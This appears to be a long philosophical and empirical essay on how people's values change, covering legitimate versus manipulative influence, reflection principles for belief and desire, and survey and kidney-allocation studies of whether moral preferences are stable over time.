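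Ammann separated process from result by describing three people who end up with the same value, a love of jazz. Daniel is an aspirant like Jane. Jazz bores him at first, and he sleeps through part of a concert a friend takes him to, but he comes to love it after several weeks of careful listening and more concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows each viewer, starts offering videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

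Ammann thinks most people will find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's objectionable, and that the objection can't be to jazz itself. She proposes that a change's legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the process and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then used methods designed to prevent her from choosing.

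Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but Finley began without Daniel's inkling that jazz might be worth the effort. The company's software also chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and such sites can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann calls the case ambiguous and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. She developed the account because AI systems are increasingly able to influence what people value. She wants their designers to avoid causing illegitimate changes without also preventing legitimate ones. Whether they can turn this aim into a formal limit on a system's influence is a further problem.

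She says that self-determination can't be a complete criterion, and that she still has to test her account against cases from parenting and education. The condition about being able to stop is also hard to apply. Suppose that after six months the cult leaves its front door unlocked. Elsa could walk out if she wanted to, but the cult has made sure that she won't want to. Daniel, once he loves jazz, doesn't want to stop listening either. Both could stop if they wanted to, so to distinguish them we would have to ask whether they can still seriously consider stopping. This is much harder to observe than whether a door is unlocked.

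One critic objected that a change could be acceptable even if the person couldn't turn back. He compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. If someone approves of a change now, and would still approve if she knew more and thought about it longer, then perhaps it doesn't matter that she couldn't have stopped in the middle. On this view, the process determines whether a change is legitimate, but whether it is acceptable also depends on what the person thinks of it.

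Ammann found this objection appealing but resisted it. She doubted that there is a single answer to what a better-informed version of someone would approve of, since several such versions might disagree, and nobody can consult them anyway. She accepted that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war, unless the process somehow left each person able to back out. She thought this was better than letting people bypass one another's judgement whenever they felt sure of the result.

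Her caution makes sense as a rule for companies and governments, which can always claim that people would approve if they knew more. It makes less sense for changes an individual makes to herself. Having a child is about as irreversible as anything people do, but a couple who have thought about it for years don't act illegitimately just because they can't reverse the decision later. Perhaps the ability to turn back matters mainly when someone else controls the process.

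The criterion also shouldn't be used to test for drift. Joan didn't direct the loss of her taste for steak, but nobody interfered with her, and she could have tried to revive it by going to a better butcher. Her preference drifted without wronging anyone. Ammann leaves open whether every change must be either legitimate or illegitimate, and Joan's may be neither.

### Children

An ordinary childhood is the most awkward case for anyone who judges changes by their history. A four-year-old doesn't choose to learn that hitting is wrong, can't stop the process, and has no settled values with which to judge it. Her parents teach her with praise, stories and punishments such as no pudding. A description that left out her age might remind someone of Elsa's cult. Yet nearly everyone acquired their deepest values this way, including the values they use to condemn cults. As Howard points out, parents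 constantly influence what their children care about without asking them, and hardly anyone thinks they shouldn't.

Ammann could reply that giving a child values is different from replacing an adult's, because the child has none to overrule. This helps in the case of a baby, but a ten-year-old has firm opinions, and her parents overrule many of them.

A more promising reply is to look at what the upbringing leaves a person able to do later. A child who has had piano lessons can give up the piano at sixteen, but the clown's son can't change his legs. Parents who teach their daughter that lying is wrong, and who answer when she asks why, also teach her how to question what they say. If they punish her for asking, they teach her not to question them. On this version of the history test, a childhood is acceptable if it leaves the adult able to examine and revise what she learned, even though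 she had no say in it at the time.

A woman who grew up in a strict religious community may look back at thirty and approve of everything about her upbringing, but she will judge it by standards her parents gave her. Her approval could show that the community taught her well, or only that its teaching was thorough. Watson would want to know whether she can see any justification for its rules or merely feels guilty when she breaks them. That is a good question about her reasons, but neither her approval nor a record of her childhood will answer it.

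### Who endorses the endorser?

Both tests therefore depend on someone's judgement, which was itself shaped by past influences. The endorsement test relies on the person whose preferences changed, and the change may have affected her judgement. Asking her whether she approves of the way she judges doesn't help, because she will use the same judgement to answer. The history test can avoid asking her, but it requires a list of acceptable processes, and the standards of the people who draw it up depend on their own histories. Elster and Christman, for example, would presumably have defended different criteria if they had grown up in the cult.

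The tests are still useful, because we can recognise some bad influences on judgement without first proving that our own judgement is sound. Exhaustion, fear, isolation and drugs make people worse at judging facts that we can check independently, so it is reasonable to distrust values that people acquire under the same conditions. The tests work best when the change leaves most of the person's judgement intact, or when a particular interference stands out from ordinary influences. They are weakest for slow changes that affect nearly everything and that nobody in particular caused.

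A change in values can have a legitimate history and still be a corruption. Suppose the lonely nineteen-year-old had joined the gang without any pressure, after asking around and thinking about it for months, and could have left whenever he liked. He would satisfy Ammann's criterion at least as well as Daniel does, but he would still have come to admire cruelty. This wouldn't surprise Ammann, because she set out to judge the process and not the result.

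A bad history doesn't show that a value is bad, either. Jazz is no worse because Elsa's cult likes it. Suppose she escapes, and for a year she can't bear to hear a saxophone. Then she hears a record in a friend's kitchen and notices that the drummer is playing slightly behind the beat, and that it's wonderful. If we judged her love of jazz only by its origin, we would have to tell her to distrust it for good. But she can now hear what Daniel hears, and she could point it out to someone who had never met the cult.

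## Judging a change by whether it responds to reasons

Elsa's love of jazz seems more respectable after that evening in the kitchen, because it now depends on the music. While she belonged to the cult, its leaders could have used the same drugs and meetings to make her love polkas. In the kitchen, if the drummer had played clumsily, she would have gone on talking to her friend.

This suggests that a change is value adoption when the person responded to something that really counts in favour of the new value, and wouldn't have changed without it. Colin passes this test if he would have kept eating bacon had he learned that pigs feel nothing. The people in the Swedish park who argued for the opposite of their own opinions fail, because they would have defended whatever answer they found on the form. Joan also fails, because she saw nothing that counted in favour of giving up steak.

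The words "wouldn't have changed without it" can mislead when something else would have caused the same change. Colin might have been engaged to a persistent vegetarian who would have worn him down within a year, even if pigs felt nothing. He would then have given up meat either way, but he actually did so because of the lives of pigs. So we should consider only the way he actually changed, and ask whether reading and arguing would have led him to the same view if the reason had been missing.

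### Trusting a later opinion

Philosophers have worked out this idea most exactly for beliefs. In the 1980s Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which connects what a person believes now with what she thinks she will believe later. The blog post *Desire Reflection* states it as

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

where P₁ is the probability she gives to a claim now, P₂ is the probability she will give it later, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". If she supposes that by tomorrow she will be 80% sure of rain on Sunday, then on that supposition she should be 80% sure of it already. This is reasonable if she will change her mind only by responding sensibly to new information. In that case, to learn that she is going to be convinced is to learn that convincing evidence exists.

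Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gave a looser version for people whose opinions are vague. A person's present opinion about an event should lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have about it. He illustrated this with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure the next morning. If the forecaster's manual implies that any possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20%, he shouldn't announce 50%, even though he hasn't seen the data yet.

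The principle has exceptions. A woman who knows that a drug in her coffee will convince her within an hour that she can fly shouldn't start believing it now. Most of the critics' examples that van Fraassen discusses resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would affect his judgement and had himself tied to the mast. *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) describes the principle as counterintuitive and names David Christensen among its critics. The usual remedy is to apply the principle only when a person expects to change her mind rationally.

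People don't always defer to the opinions they expect to hold later, and these exceptions are useful for judging changes in values. Someone who expects to adopt a new opinion but has no inclination to defer to it doesn't think she is about to learn anything. Parfit's junior doctor did defer, expecting to grow wiser.

### The same principle for desires

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposed a counterpart called Desire Reflection:

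Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

How desirable a person finds something now should equal the probability-weighted average of how desirable she might find it later. Arntzenius explicitly allows that someone who follows this principle can rationally foresee a change in her tastes. For example, a man can like bananas better than oranges today and know that tomorrow he will like oranges better. But he violates the principle if he wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning he will want an orange for that lunch.

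Arntzenius describes a customer at a drinks stand who has a similar problem. Today she would pay ten cents to change her order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, and tomorrow she will pay another ten cents to change it back. She might foresee this and decline to pay. Arntzenius still finds something deeply worrying about desires that switch so predictably.

The rest of the argument depends only on a weaker principle, that learning something shouldn't by itself shift a person's desires in a direction she could have predicted. If a friend shares all your beliefs and desires, then learns something more that he isn't allowed to tell you, you should still take his advice. Your better-informed later self is in the same position as that friend.

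*Desire Reflection* argues that the averaged principle is still too strong. Mary can buy a one-dollar lottery ticket that gives her an even chance of winning a thousand dollars. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her one chance in ten thousand of winning. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later she forgets whether she did, and learns only whether she has won. Whether she has won or lost, she will then hope that she didn't spend the dollar. She can be certain of this now, and she is still right to buy the ticket. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce similarly holds, against Arntzenius, that in some odd cases a person can rationally do what she knows she will regret.

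Mary's case is no problem for the version that uses "supposing that". If we suppose that she will later put a value of a thousand dollars on not having bought a ticket, we are supposing that she has won, and winning without buying a ticket is worth a thousand dollars to her today too. But her case does show that desires don't average out the way beliefs do.

Love is a harder case, as Harman's example of the teenage mother showed. The blog post *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008) begins by suggesting that preferences based on love can be, strictly speaking, unwarranted, but are biases we can be glad people have. Whether or not that is right, the mother's love isn't a discovery about which life would have been better. The averaging principle is therefore safer when applied to what someone judges worthwhile than to everything she wants.

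### A year of Noh

Ruth is 40% confident that Noh, the slow masked drama of Japan, has great worth, and she plans to study it for a year. She thinks she has a 40% chance of ending the year 70% confident, and a 60% chance of ending it 20% confident. The average is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.4

which is where she is now. She expects her opinion to move, but on balance she can't say in which direction. If she could, she should have moved already.

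If Ruth trusts herself to respond sensibly to what she sees, her figures also imply how well the year will distinguish good art from bad. If Noh has great worth, her chance of reaching 70% is (0.4 × 0.7)/0.4, or 0.7. If it doesn't, her chance is (0.4 × 0.3)/0.6, or 0.2. She is three and a half times as likely to finish at 70% if Noh has great worth as she is if it doesn't, so finishing there is evidence that it does.

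But Ruth may suspect that anyone who spends a year on something difficult and expensive ends up admiring it. If she expects to be 90% confident whatever Noh is like, her future enthusiasm is no evidence about Noh, and she should stay at 40%. The year of study would then be like the drug in the coffee. She may find this hard to remember when the year is over, so she should write it down beforehand.

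Passing the averaging test isn't enough, however. A hypnotist could toss a weighted coin and leave Ruth at 70% if it landed heads and at 20% if it landed tails. With a 40% chance of heads, the average would still be 40%, although the coin would determine her opinion. A taste that drifts at random can pass the test too, because it has no predictable direction. Ruth also has to ask whether she would reach a different opinion if Noh were bad.

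Ruth can partly find out by looking for people who spent a year on some art that even its teachers don't think much of, and seeing whether they came out just as devoted. She should also talk to people who gave up Noh, because nearly everyone still attending in the third year will have decided that it was worth it. If familiarity alone adds about fifteen points to everyone's confidence, she can expect to finish at 85% or 35%, and subtract the fifteen. She can correct for this kind of bias as long as the result still depends on what Noh is like.

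The test covers only Ruth's judgement of what Noh is worth, not how much she likes it. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* contrasts a diner who stops wanting his sushi when he learns that the fish is old with a man who tires of his favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand. The diner's new preference derives from a new belief, but the other man's taste itself has changed, and he could have predicted this for months without being irrational. Ruth could likewise be almost certain that she will enjoy Noh more next year. She would go wrong only if she treated the extra enjoyment as a discovery about Noh.

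Ruth may also have no figure to start from. Callard's music student has only a dim sense that she is missing something, and probably couldn't put a percentage on it. Van Fraassen's looser principle allows for this, but if Ruth says "somewhere between 5% and 95%", almost any later opinion falls within the range and the test rules out very little. Ruth might also come to admire something in Noh that she has no concept of now, so the claim she ends up 70% sure of isn't quite the one she began with.

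### Does wanting follow believing?

Ruth's percentages describe beliefs, but people who adopt values also come to want different things. So the test needs a link between a rational person's desires and her beliefs about what is good, so that the two change together. In 1988 David Lewis argued that the most obvious link is impossible. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out a simple version of his argument and the main replies.

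The obvious link, which Lewis called Desire-as-Belief, is that a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. Take a woman who is 40% confident that it would be good for her town's opera house to reopen. On a scale from zero to one, she should want it to reopen to degree 0.4. Lewis also assumed that finding out that the opera house really is reopening wouldn't change how much she wants this. If her desire stays the same, then by Desire-as-Belief her confidence that reopening is good has to stay the same too. In symbols, writing A for the reopening and Å for the claim that it would be good,

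P(Å) = P(Å | A)

The trouble is that she can't keep this up as she learns other things. Say she thinks the opera house is as likely to reopen as not. She then has four possibilities to consider:

| | Reopening would be good | Reopening wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| It reopens | 20% | 30% |
| It stays shut | 20% | 30% |

A reliable friend on the council tells her that the last possibility, where the building stays shut and reopening wouldn't have been good anyway, is not the actual one. She rules it out and scales up the probabilities of the other three in proportion. Her confidence that reopening would be good rises to 40/70, or about 57%, but her confidence that it would be good supposing that it happens is still 20/50, or 40%. The two figures were supposed to be equal, yet they now differ even though she only revised her beliefs in the standard way.

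*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* traces the problem to the assumption that learning of the reopening leaves her desire unchanged. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the strength of a desire is usually understood as how welcome the news would be. Someone who is almost certain she will survive the day won't be thrilled to hear it. As a person becomes surer of a good thing, its news value falls towards that of no news, so the assumption is false in Jeffrey's theory. Someone who thinks value is objective may object that how good the opera is can't depend on how likely it is to reopen. The paper replies that the ranking of possible outcomes needn't change when the numbers do, because the numbers measure each outcome against what she already expects.

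Desire-as-Belief has another fault, which is that it leaves no room for degrees of goodness. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you want both of them saved about twice as much as you want Ann saved alone. But you can't be twice as confident as nearly certain. John Broome had already suggested a better link in 1991, on which a person should want something to the degree that she expects good from it:

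V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Here Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i. The numbers in this example are made up and ignore the shifts in scale just mentioned. A season of Noh is worth 10 to Ruth if Noh is great and 2 if it isn't. If she is 40% confident that it's great, she should want the season to degree 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2. After a good year of study the figure would be 7.6, and after a disappointing one 3.6. A good year has a 40% chance and a disappointing one 60%, so the weighted average is also 5.2. In a simple case like hers, then, desires do obey Arntzenius's principle.

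*Desire Beyond Belief*, by Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, offers a different response to Lewis's argument: his result doesn't hold if whether something is good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging it, as some theories of ethics imply. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* concludes that even Broome's link needs something like this, because learning something must be able to change which outcomes count as good to a given degree.

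So the link is a requirement of rationality, but people don't always meet it. Like Callard with opera, Ruth might finish the year convinced of Noh's value but reluctant to go out to see it, and her new judgement could still pass the test.

### When a reason starts to count

Some people change without learning anything. Colin may have known for years how farmers keep pigs, and shrugged it off until one day he couldn't. The decision theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List published a model in 2013 that fits such cases. They suppose that each option has many properties, of which only some motivate a person at a given time. Someone prefers x to y, or is indifferent between them, exactly when

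M(x) ≥ M(y)

where M is the set of properties that motivate him now, M(x) contains those of them that x has, and ≥ is a fixed ranking of such bundles. His preferences between options change when M changes.

Colin is choosing between a bacon sandwich, which is tasty but involved an animal's suffering, and a falafel, which is cheap. While only taste and price motivate him, he compares "tasty" with "cheap" and orders the bacon. Once suffering also motivates him, he compares "tasty and involves suffering" with "cheap" and orders the falafel. He has learned nothing new about pigs, and his ranking of bundles of properties hasn't changed.

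An observer could check one consequence of the model. If a property starts to motivate someone, it should affect his attitude to everything that has it, but not his preferences between things that lack it. Colin should therefore have second thoughts about leather shoes and gelatine, but still prefer falafel to chips if he did before. Joan's distaste for steak gives her no reason to reconsider shoes. This fits Rozin and colleagues' finding that moral vegetarians rejected a wider range of animal foods than health vegetarians did.

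In Dietrich and List's model, however, a motivating reason is whatever moves a person, good or bad. An advertiser can get someone to start caring that the neighbours have a bigger car. Drift fits the model just as well, since we can say that the richness of steak stopped motivating Joan and the pleasure of finding the right word stopped motivating Parfit's former poet. The model can show us which features a preference changed through, but not whether those features deserved to count. Because the ranking of bundles is fixed, the basic model also can't easily describe a man who has always cared about both money and free time and gradually comes to care more about time.

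### Removing a mistake

The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed a way to judge whether a change was an improvement without first settling what deserves to count. He thought people can seldom prove that an outlook is correct, but can often show that moving from one outlook to another was a gain. They can show this if the person resolved a contradiction or confusion, or noticed something important the old outlook had left out.

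In one of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When he realises that people can, he stops doubting that he loves her. He can tell that his present view is better than his old one without a general theory of love, because he remembers the confusion and how he resolved it.

Ruth could use this test without starting from a percentage. At the end of the year she might say she used to think the actors were slow because nothing was happening, but now sees them holding back a movement the drums have led her to expect. She could play her younger self the recording and point to where this happens. If she can only say that Noh has grown on her, she hasn't identified a mistake in her earlier view.

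The young recruit may also have noticed something about loyalty, but he no longer notices how frightened the shopkeepers are when he comes to collect money. Taylor's test is most useful here if we also consider the reverse change. If he left the gang at thirty, he could start noticing the shopkeepers' fear again without forgetting what he had learned about loyalty, whereas he had to stop noticing it to settle into the gang.

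Other changes look like gains in both directions. A lawyer who enters a convent may say that she had failed to appreciate silence, and if she returns to the law ten years later, she may say that she had been ignoring injustice. She could be right both times, so Taylor's test can't determine which life she should choose. It also matters whether removing the mistake caused the change. The man who got bored with Venice before he found fault with it may have corrected a real error, but that isn't why he stopped caring about the city.

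### What is there to track?

All these tests assume that some things really count in favour of a value. Philosophers disagree about what that means, and the difference between drift and adoption depends partly on who is right.

Some philosophers, including Parfit in his later work, think that certain things are worth wanting whether or not anybody cares about them. On this view, a person adopts a value when she comes to hold it because of what makes it worth holding, and the recruit is mistaken however content he is. This view draws the sharpest distinction between drift and adoption, but it makes it harder to ask what would have happened otherwise. Most people who hold it think that basic truths about value couldn't have been different, so it is hard to say what Colin would have thought if suffering hadn't mattered. We can ask what he would have thought if pigs didn't suffer. The answer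 may show that he responds to suffering, but not that suffering matters.

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street raised a more serious difficulty. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people tend to value, favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors have children. If value is independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those attitudes to match it. Street rejected as poor science the claim that our ancestors survived better because they could detect what is truly valuable. People can correct their inherited attitudes through reflection, but in her view only by relying on other attitudes with a similar history. If she is right, and value is independent of us, Colin's sympathy for pigs may ultimately be as arbitrary as Joan's palate.

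Street concluded that value isn't independent of us. She thinks what is worthwhile for a person depends on what follows from everything else that person values, together with the ordinary facts. This puts her in the tradition of Hume, but she thinks people can still make mistakes. If Colin was always outraged by cruelty to dogs and could find no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, his indifference to pigs was a mistake by his own standards, and he corrected it. Joan's other values and the facts gave her no reason to go off steak. So we can still distinguish arbitrary drift from a response to reasons when a change leaves most of a person's outlook in place.

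A change has to be judged by the outlook the person had before it. Otherwise the brainwashers who worked on Beth could make devotion to philosophy correct for her just by altering enough of her other values to match. But then a new value that the old outlook doesn't support can't count as a discovery, and if someone's whole outlook changes, there is no shared standard by which she has learned something or gone wrong. Street accepted that a perfectly consistent tyrant who cared only about making others suffer would be making no mistake and would have reason to torture people. On her view, we can call the recruit's change a corruption by our standards or by his old ones, but there is no further standard he has failed to meet.

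Her view also raises a problem for Ruth's calculation. A commenter on *Desire Reflection* imagined running over high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow he will rightly believe that the hurdles are easy to clear, but he shouldn't believe it today. Reflection works only for claims whose truth doesn't change in the meantime. If what is worthwhile for Ruth depends on what she values, a year of Noh may make Noh worthwhile for her when it wasn't before. Her later confidence could then be justified without being evidence that Noh is worthwhile for her now.

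Other philosophers, such as Simon Blackburn, think that people who call something worthwhile are expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. When someone with this view says that Colin responded to what really matters, she is approving of being moved by the suffering of animals. She can add that their suffering would matter even if nobody cared, since she also disapproves of the indifferent people she is imagining. So she can still sincerely distinguish Colin's change from corruption. But an admirer of the gang will count different changes as corruption, and on this view no independent fact shows which of them is right.

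She also needs to explain what Ruth's 40% is. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that people can vary both in how good they think something is and in how sure they are of that judgment. The strength of an attitude such as a desire seems to account for only one of these. Philosophers have proposed ways to account for the other, but until one of these proposals works, those who take this view can't use the averaging test as it stands.

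Even if these questions are left open, Joan and Colin still differ. If, soon after they stopped eating meat, both had seen good evidence that farm animals feel nothing, Colin would have had to reconsider his decision, while Joan would have kept choosing fish over meat.

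## What repeated choices reveal about the kind of change

A supermarket has only a record of what Joan and Colin bought, so it can't show them new evidence about farm animals and see how they react. Both of them eventually stopped buying meat, but the speed of the decline is a poor guide to its cause. Joan's purchases tailed off over a few years, yet a bad oyster can put someone off a food in one evening, and Colin might have taken years to act on what he believed.

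A better record would contain one person's answers to the same question on many occasions. Noise, drift and value adoption should each produce a different pattern in those answers, and researchers have looked for these patterns in surveys and in choices about who should get a donated kidney.

### What each kind of change predicts

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of someone who answers the same survey question every year:

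yₜ = U + vₜ

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer in year t, and vₜ is whatever influences the person that year. In the first model, she has a settled tendency U, and each influence affects only one answer. In the second, she starts from last year's answer, so every influence carries over into later years.

Real people can waver and change lastingly at the same time. If n is the variance of the passing influences, d is the variance of each year's lasting change, and all of them are independent and average out to zero, then the expected squared difference between two answers k years apart is

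2n + kd

Drift makes answers disagree more as the time between them grows. If n is 1 and d is 0.5, the figure is 2.5 for answers one year apart and 7 for answers ten years apart. With noise alone, d is zero and the time between answers makes no difference.

Adopting a new value can also make a person's answers more likely to differ when she gives them further apart in time, because a longer gap is more likely to include the moment when she changed. But once she has adopted the value, her answers should settle into a new pattern, and her answers to related questions should fit it. Someone who comes to think that patients shouldn't suffer for their past mistakes should stop counting a patient's drinking against him, and probably his criminal record too.

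Neither sign of adoption is conclusive, because Joan's distaste also eventually settled and spread from steak to other meat. Kiley and Vaisey avoid the problem by counting any move to a new baseline as "updating", whatever caused it, so their method can distinguish lasting change from noise but not adoption from drift.

A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), examined 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. In the settled model, a person's answers vary around a settled tendency, so any of the three is equally likely to be the odd one out. In the updating model, changes last, so the middle answer should seldom be the odd one out, since that would require changing and then changing back. Three separate groups of people answered most of the questions,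 which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

One of the three questions that showed updating in every group was whether the person had a gun at home. This is a reason to trust the method, since people who buy a gun usually keep it. But the method can't show how many people changed, and it can miss lasting changes that only a few people make. A survey in which attitudes to meat look settled could still include several people who, like Colin, changed theirs lastingly.

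Passing influences may also last longer than a day. A woman who is miserable for a fortnight may answer gloomily on Monday and again on Thursday, then return to normal. Her answers would disagree more as the time between them grew from days to weeks, which would look like drift until that time exceeded the length of the mood.

Asking the same question twice in one session also helps. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, treat contradictions within a short session as random error, such as misreading the question, and use them to estimate how much of the disagreement between sessions reflects a real change. For example, if a person misstates her preference 5% of the time, two answers from the same session will disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the time. If answers from different sessions disagree 20% of the time, her true preference must have differed between the two sessions in about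 13% of cases. In experiments on gambles, people reversed their choices less often between sessions that were close together. However, the calculation can't show whether a change is permanent, and a shift caused by a week's low mood would count as real.

### Who should get the kidney?

Developers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views often ask people to choose between pairs of options, train a model to predict the choices, and never ask the same people again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked whether one round of questions was enough. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

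Six pairs of patients came up in every session. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals repeated their own answer about 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided people in the second study, the figure was 86 to 88%. Only five of the 52 people never contradicted themselves. Accidental selections explain little of this, because in that study a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

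Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), with up to five sessions per person, about two days apart. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features: child dependents, years of life they would gain, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, the hours they could work afterwards, time on the waiting list and the risk of rejecting the organ. The pairs ranged from the easiest, where seven features favoured the same patient, to the hardest, where the features were split four against four. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

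The first measure, response stability, is the fraction of times a person made her more common choice between the same two patients. If she saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times, her score is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, for someone who chose each patient equally often.

This score doesn't depend on the order of the answers. If the two exceptions both came in the last session, the woman may have changed her mind. If one came in the second session and the other in the fourth, she was probably wavering. Birnbaum and Wan recommend separating contradictions within a session from those between sessions. Keswani and colleagues could have done this because the pairs appeared twice in each session, but they don't report that comparison.

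For the second measure, model stability, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model gives every feature a weight and predicts which patient the person would choose. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs and calculated

(p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is how often the two models agreed and p_exp is how often they would have agreed by chance. If they agreed on 80% of pairs and chance would have produced 50%, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1.

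The third measure, model entropy, describes how widely a person spread her attention:

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is feature k's share of the total influence on her predicted choices. Someone who looked only at the waiting list would score 0, and someone who gave all eight features equal influence would score about 2.08.

### What the answers showed

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when their other answers suggested they found the two patients about equally deserving, when they used more features, and when they took longer to decide.

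Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the inconsistency wasn't merely random. But noise as defined here would produce the first link too. When a woman thinks one patient has a far stronger claim, a small shift in her judgement won't change her choice, but it easily will if the claims are nearly equal. If she thinks they are exactly equal, she can choose one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her view or making a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the patients will still care which of them she chooses.

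The best evidence of lasting change is that model stability was lower for sessions that were further apart. The correlation was weak (rho = −0.12, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfectly steady decline). Practice alone could also explain it, because the longest gaps tend to involve the first session, when people were still getting used to the task.

A low model stability score doesn't show that anyone changed, either. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who always followed the same rule, giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then breaking ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to separate simulated sessions agreed only about 88% of the time, because one session's answers aren't enough to pin the rule down. The figure for real people in both studies was about 80%, so more than half of the disagreement between their sessions could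 have arisen even if they had been perfectly consistent. Models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time, only slightly less than models of the same person, but the models used to compare different people were more precise because they drew on all of each person's sessions.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which produced four groups:

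| Group | People | Features they used |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | Few at first, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Steady answers, changing models | 49 | More at first, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Changing answers, steady models | 55 | Many throughout |
| Changing answers, changing models | 153 | The most throughout, with large shifts in how much each one counted |

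The labels are relative, since a division at the median puts about half the people on the unsteady side however steady everyone is.

The last group looks most like people whose values were changing, but the measure behind that impression doesn't distinguish steady movement in one direction from movement back and forth. The researchers measured how far a person's weights had shifted by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next. A man who gives more weight to dependents in the second session, less in the third, and more again in the fourth will have a large total but may end near where he started. Because the total can never fall, its rise over the sessions isn't evidence of drift. Comparing the first session directly with the last would be more informative. The people in this group also answered faster than those whose answers changed while their models stayed steady, which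 suggests that some of them were less careful.

Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was only 5 points for a single language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse than the individual networks for all four groups.

Noise should make these errors high from the start, while lasting change should make them grow as the network's training data gets older. For the least stable group, the researchers trained the network on one session and tested it on the later ones. Its errors increased with time when the training session was the first, third or fourth, but not clearly when it was the second. So some of these people's preferences probably did change over those days, though the test can't show whether they changed for a reason.

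### Tired or decided?

Two people could give identical answers to every question in all five sessions but change their choices for different reasons. Suppose both weigh all eight features in the first session and choose almost entirely by years of life gained in the fifth. One is tired of the task and has found a quick way to get through it. The other has thought about what a kidney is for and concluded that the extra years matter far more than the patient's weight or job.

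Keswani and colleagues found this kind of simplification in both groups with steady answers, and offer both explanations. If people were tired, a system that learns from them should probably rely on their earlier, more careful choices, but if they were working out what they thought, their later choices are the better guide. The high number of features in the other two groups is just as ambiguous. Those people may not have formed a view yet, or may have believed that a decision about someone's life should be considered afresh every time. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show why an individual changed.

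Closer analysis of the choices might narrow the possible explanations. If people simplify because they tire within a session, they should use fewer features by the end of each session and recover by the next one. People who simplify because they have reached a conclusion should do so from the first question, but so will people who are bored with the whole study.

Related cases could help in the same way. A person who has concluded that years of life matter most should presumably favour the same kind of patient when allocating hospital beds or vaccines, while a person with a short cut for kidneys might start afresh with beds. But a short cut could carry over as easily as a conviction, and a person with a conviction might have good reason to treat vaccines differently. The researchers would therefore have to know a person's reason before they could say which cases are related.

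### Asking for more than choices

The obvious way to find out why people changed is to ask them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, did this with dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the second ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the first. To find out whether people had thought about the dilemmas between the two ratings and changed their minds, the researchers invited them back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 of those who returned.

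The odds that someone would change a rating later were about three times as high if they had already changed it between the first two rounds. If people had changed their minds for reasons, most of the new judgements should have lasted. About 16% of people said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one of them, but they made less than a fifth of the changes in the ratings, and some of them hadn't changed any ratings. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking didn't change their ratings more often. Most of the changes were therefore probably noise, although a minority may have been genuine changes of mind.

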